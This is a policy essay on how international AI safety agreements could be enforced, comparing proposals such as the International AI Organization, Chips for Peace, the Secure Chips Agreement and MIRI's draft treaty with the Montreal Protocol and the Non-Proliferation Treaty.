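Evidence of a breach is of little use to governments that have not agreed how to respond. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, leaves the response to confirmed breaches for future work. Other researchers have drafted agreements under which states would promise to punish breaches together and reward members that comply. The drafts differ on who decides that a breach has occurred, who imposes sanctions, what compliant members receive, and what happens if the strongest member breaks the rules.

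### Four designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if its AI regulation met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

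Two other proposals offer chips more directly as a reward. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and cloud services from countries that refuse to do the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import advanced chips in large numbers only if a new international agency had found that it met safety and security standards. A state that failed could regain access by correcting its rules.

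MIRI wants to halt development towards artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and require approval for runs above 10²². Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research that could make AI systems more capable.

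| Proposal | Who decides on a breach | Who imposes the sanction | What compliant members receive | If the strongest member breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | The organisation, through certification | Each member, through its trade laws | Trade in AI products and possibly chips | Other members would have to ban its AI products |
| Chips for Peace | Expert inspectors and fellow members | Members that control chips and cloud services | Chips, plus help such as cheap access to models | Members would need procedures to restrain it, which are still to be designed |
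| Secure Chips Agreement | An international AI agency | States that export chips and chip-making tools | Advanced chips | The plan has no separate penalty |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A council of the United States and China | The council, or a member acting alone in an emergency | Chips under supervision, for permitted uses | The other leading power could act alone |

### Who would judge the United States?

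Trager and colleagues based their proposal partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks become wary of a listed country, so its government has a strong reason to reform. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on who really owns a company, but it rated other parts of the American system highly and did not list the country. The United Arab Emirates was listed for two years from 2022. A similar organisation for AI might also find it much easier to withdraw a certificate from the Emirates than from the United States, which designs most of the chips.

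MIRI's draft treaty gives the two strongest members an explicit veto. The council must agree unanimously before ordering an inspection of a suspected site, so either power could block an inspection of its own data centres. It could also block a finding against itself. Each would run its own verification, with full access to the evidence the treaty's technical staff collected. If one caught the other cheating, it could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, and the council would review them afterwards.

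Against the United States or China, the draft therefore falls back on the threats of sabotage discussed earlier. It limits such attacks somewhat by requiring an attacking state to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. Two great powers would probably refuse to be outvoted on such matters, but other members would have no vote on amendments at all, even those that changed their own obligations.

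Scher and colleagues compare their council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the Board has 35 members and can decide by majority. In September 2005 it voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its obligations. Any binding penalty then had to come from the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. An AI agreement could also separate the decision that a state has broken the rules from the decision to penalize it. The United States then couldn't prevent a published finding against it, though it might still escape a penalty.

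The judge also needs a rule it can apply. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause development when the risk is unacceptable. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make safety tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so two institutes could honestly disagree. Most of the proposals they reviewed start from training compute, which is easier to measure, but the suggested thresholds vary by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

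These agreements might not cover governments' own projects. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. A state could keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no regulator had seen. O'Keefe thinks his plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development, and warns that governments may be lenient towards national champions.

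### What chips can buy

The United States already uses access to AI to attract partners. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended deeper technology partnerships to draw countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, towards the United States. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. These offers reward alignment with Washington, so they are evidence that AI access is attractive, but not that countries would accept safety rules to get it.

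The value of the reward depends on how likely members think they are to receive it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would gain 40 from a steady supply of advanced chips and lose 10 by adopting the safety rules. Joining is worthwhile if the country thinks its chance of getting the chips is above 25%. If it also had to give up a domestic chip programme worth 20, the chance would have to be above 75%. A moderately reliable supplier could therefore persuade a country to regulate its developers, but not to give up its own chip programme.

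Members have to worry about the recipient's reliability too. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting the state compute instead would solve that problem, since the owner could end the lease. But the recipient would then have little protection if the owner broke the agreement first.

O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help design the benefits from the start, because many of them feel that the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have fallen short. China may also offer them technology with fewer conditions.

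### The smallest coalition that could restrain outsiders

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can restrain non-members if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Non-members could not buy new chips or rent the coalition's chips for forbidden work, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would also offer supervised compute to members, ban imports of AI services from non-members and, as a last resort, sabotage a forbidden project.

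Belfield counts five states that must take part in the chip controls: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He points out that each nuclear-related item controlled by supplier states has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A register of advanced chips could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

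Taiwan could join such an agreement despite its disputed status. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

To enforce a rule on testing or incident reporting, those five could put great pressure on any country without a chip industry. A developer in Brazil, for example, would have nowhere else to get a large supply of the best chips. Existing chips would still be a problem, because about 18% of the compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. The coalition would also need the cooperation of the countries that host most of that compute.

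An agreement would be much harder to enforce against China. If all the chips in Huawei's Horinger data centre ran together at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. The five suppliers could keep China from matching American compute, but they couldn't impose MIRI's limit on China. A halt would require China to join as a sixth member, and Chinese leaders would have to want a halt. Belfield's agreement would at least offer China a way to get the chip controls relaxed, though he thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely.

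The coalition would fail more completely if the United States declined to join. On the same assumptions, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 24 minutes. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop supplying American companies, but that would only limit future growth. Scher and colleagues consider an agreement viable only if both the United States and China join. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

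Better algorithms would weaken even a coalition of all six. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring because they would need about two years to reach the prohibited threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, then in three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 27 days. The draft therefore restricts research and would forbid members' citizens from helping with banned work abroad. The MIRI team admits that even a few researchers who moved to a non-member could make a disproportionate difference there.

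The claim about partial coalitions therefore holds against countries that import their chips, for as long as dangerous models need many chips, but not against either of the two countries that lead in AI.

### What middle powers could do alone

Some researchers hope that other countries could act even if the United States and China refused. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, proposes a coalition that would use trade restrictions, among other means, to deter any country, including those two, from building superintelligence.

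Middle powers control some of the most important parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could stop servicing the lithography machines that TSMC and Intel use, and South Korea could withhold memory. A developer that received no new chips would soon fall far behind its competitors, although it could keep training on the ones it had.

They could also close their markets to a developer. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people between them, more than twice as many as the United States. A joint threat from all six would be much larger than Australia's alone. If they agreed on the same conditions for sale, the developer would also have less reason to hold a model back in one place and release it untested in another.

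But these countries depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by stopping Dutch production, though that would hurt American chip companies too. It could also cut off chips and cloud services, or cast doubt on its promises of military protection.

A coalition could share some of the losses from retaliation. Suppose enforcement is worth 5 to each of eight countries, including the Netherlands, but the Netherlands would lose 20 from American retaliation and so would not act alone. If the other seven compensated it so that each of the eight lost 2.5, each would still gain 2.5 by acting. Since December 2023, the EU has had a legal instrument of roughly this kind, which allows it to respond jointly when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member. But money and tariffs can't replace American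 military protection, and countries differ in how much they need it. Washington could also offer individual members better access to chips if they left the coalition.

Middle powers would probably do better to begin with demands that place little burden on a frontier developer. OpenAI could easily meet a shared duty to report incidents within days, and refusing would not be worth losing six markets. A demand to stop training larger models would threaten the company's whole strategy, and the US government would probably defend the company.

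### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known case of trade measures bringing outsiders into an agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not export them to those countries either. They also agreed to ban imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

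By 2009 every UN member state had joined the treaty, which has since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. South Korea joined in 1992, when its electronics and appliance exports were at risk. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade measures were crucial, because each country that joined left those outside with fewer places to sell.

Money mattered as well. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through a fund, which has since provided more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both the fund and the trade measures were in place by then, so it is hard to say how much each influenced their decisions.

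Part of this record counts against Trager and colleagues' plan. The treaty required its members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent, and in 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would face the same problem on a far larger scale, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, since customs officers wouldn't have to trace the history of every product.

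The trade measures exempted non-members that could show they were complying. This helped Taiwan, which could not join. It also showed outsiders that the penalty was for using the chemicals and not for staying out of the agreement, an assurance that American chip controls don't give them.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would not. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the American producer DuPont expected to profit from them. American regulators had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting the chemicals even if no other country did, so the strongest member had little reason to cheat. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after Chinese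 authorities took action, without any trade penalty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, the other members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under IAEA inspection. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The same five states hold the vetoes in the UN Security Council, so they help enforce a rule that binds them much less than it binds others.

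Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many countries.

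Four of the nine nuclear-armed states obtained their weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Security Council sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons. Scher and colleagues see this as the NPT's main warning because they think one superintelligence built anywhere could be a catastrophe. Their draft agreement would therefore require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. North Korea would hardly have agreed to equivalent terms, so the clause would work only against a country that others could coerce.

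The unequal obligations have not caused widespread cheating, but they seem to have made the rules harder to tighten. Brazil has refused a protocol that would give inspectors wider access, and its 2008 defence strategy made accepting further restrictions conditional on the nuclear states' progress in disarming. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration at how slowly the five were disarming. None of the nuclear states has joined it.

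Resentment of this kind could damage an AI agreement sooner. The nuclear rule could stay much the same for decades because a bomb needs roughly as much uranium now as it did in 1970. An AI agreement would have to lower its compute thresholds repeatedly as algorithms improved, and each reduction would further restrict countries that already thought the arrangement unfair.

Exceptions for friends have weakened the NPT as well. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, though it later referred Iran. Iran's programme was far larger and it had concealed more, so the difference may have been justified, but Iranian officials could cite it as unequal treatment. In 2008 the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to allow trade with India, which had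 tested bombs and never joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for such trade could reasonably feel that India had got the same benefit while keeping its weapons.

The Montreal Protocol was also unequal, but it required more of rich countries, which acted first and helped pay for the others. Belfield expects critics to say his agreement divides the world as the NPT does, and thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their imports. The criticism would be fairer if American developers escaped the inspections that Emirati ones had to accept. MIRI's draft avoids part of the NPT's problem because its training limits would also bind the United States and China, but those two countries would keep the power to interpret and change the limits.

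### Does concentration make an agreement easier or less stable?

Supporters of these plans see concentrated compute as an opportunity, because a handful of governments and companies could put an agreement into effect without waiting for nearly 200 countries. But Belfield and the MIRI team expect their plans to become harder to carry out if training needs less compute or more countries learn to make the chips.

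Sceptics argue that the same concentration leaves nobody able to hold the United States to its promises. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given close allies almost unrestricted access to American chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When the United States abandoned the rule, any ally that had planned around this access had no way to object.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a more serious example. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. European governments wanted to preserve the agreement and set up a company to handle trade with Iran outside the dollar system, but it completed only one transaction. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The other parties could not deliver the promised relief because it depended on a financial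 system that the United States controlled. Taiwan and the Netherlands would be in a similar position if Washington stopped chip deliveries to a country that was complying with a safety agreement.

Strong states sometimes bind themselves. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States accepted institutional limits on its power after 1945 so that weaker countries would fear domination less and cooperate more. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States also accepted naval equality with Britain and scrapped ships, although it could have outbuilt every other navy. It could not have replaced those ships quickly if it had abandoned the treaty.

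It is easier for a state to undo an institution than to rebuild scrapped ships. The United States helped create the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes and complied with many rulings against it. It later concluded that the appeal judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the appeal body had too few judges to hear a case.

Which side is right about AI depends largely on how much the United States would have to give up to follow the rule. Concentration helps with a rule that American leaders want anyway, such as one against selling chips to a country that ignores dangerous models. They would have little reason to cheat, as with the ozone treaty. The United States would lose its lead if it halted frontier training, and having few signatories would not make its promise to halt reliable. The Montreal Protocol and the NPT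 provide no example of weaker members forcing the strongest to keep a promise that required a major sacrifice.

### Shared control and guaranteed access

Hardware might constrain the leading state if institutions can't. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

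If the United States and China each had a switch that could shut down the other's compute, the United States would be more restrained, because China's switch would threaten roughly seven times as much compute as the American one. That would make an American promise much more believable, but it is also a good reason to expect the United States to refuse. Both sides would have to worry about hackers and false alarms, since a mistaken shutdown could not be reversed.

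In *Part III* of a study of chips that enforce rules themselves, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a less drastic form of shared control. Each device would contain two security processors, one made by each bloc, and would lock if their outputs didn't match. Neither side could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to cheat. They suggest this might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the price of a chip.

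Production would also need guarding. Aarne and Petrie would station staff from each bloc in the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand produced, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device.

Shared chips could also protect members' access. If no single government could change the rules or switch off a compliant member's chips, the member would have less to fear from an American election. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules that would apply when the parties disagreed and serve as a kind of bill of rights. These protections would cover only chips already delivered. A member would still need new chips every year to keep up, and the United States could stop designing or licensing them.

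Nuclear suppliers have addressed a similar fear with a fuel reserve. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy some if it loses its normal supply through no fault of its own. Stored AI chips, unlike uranium, would soon be outdated. An AI reserve would therefore work better as rented computing capacity that members kept renewing, spread over several countries so that no single host could close it.

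If such a reserve could supply a member for many years, expulsion would no longer harm it, and the agreement would lose its main sanction. A reserve that lasted about six months could carry a compliant country through a political dispute while it looked for another supplier. For expulsion to remain an effective sanction, the agreement would have to close the reserve to any member that the agency had found in breach.
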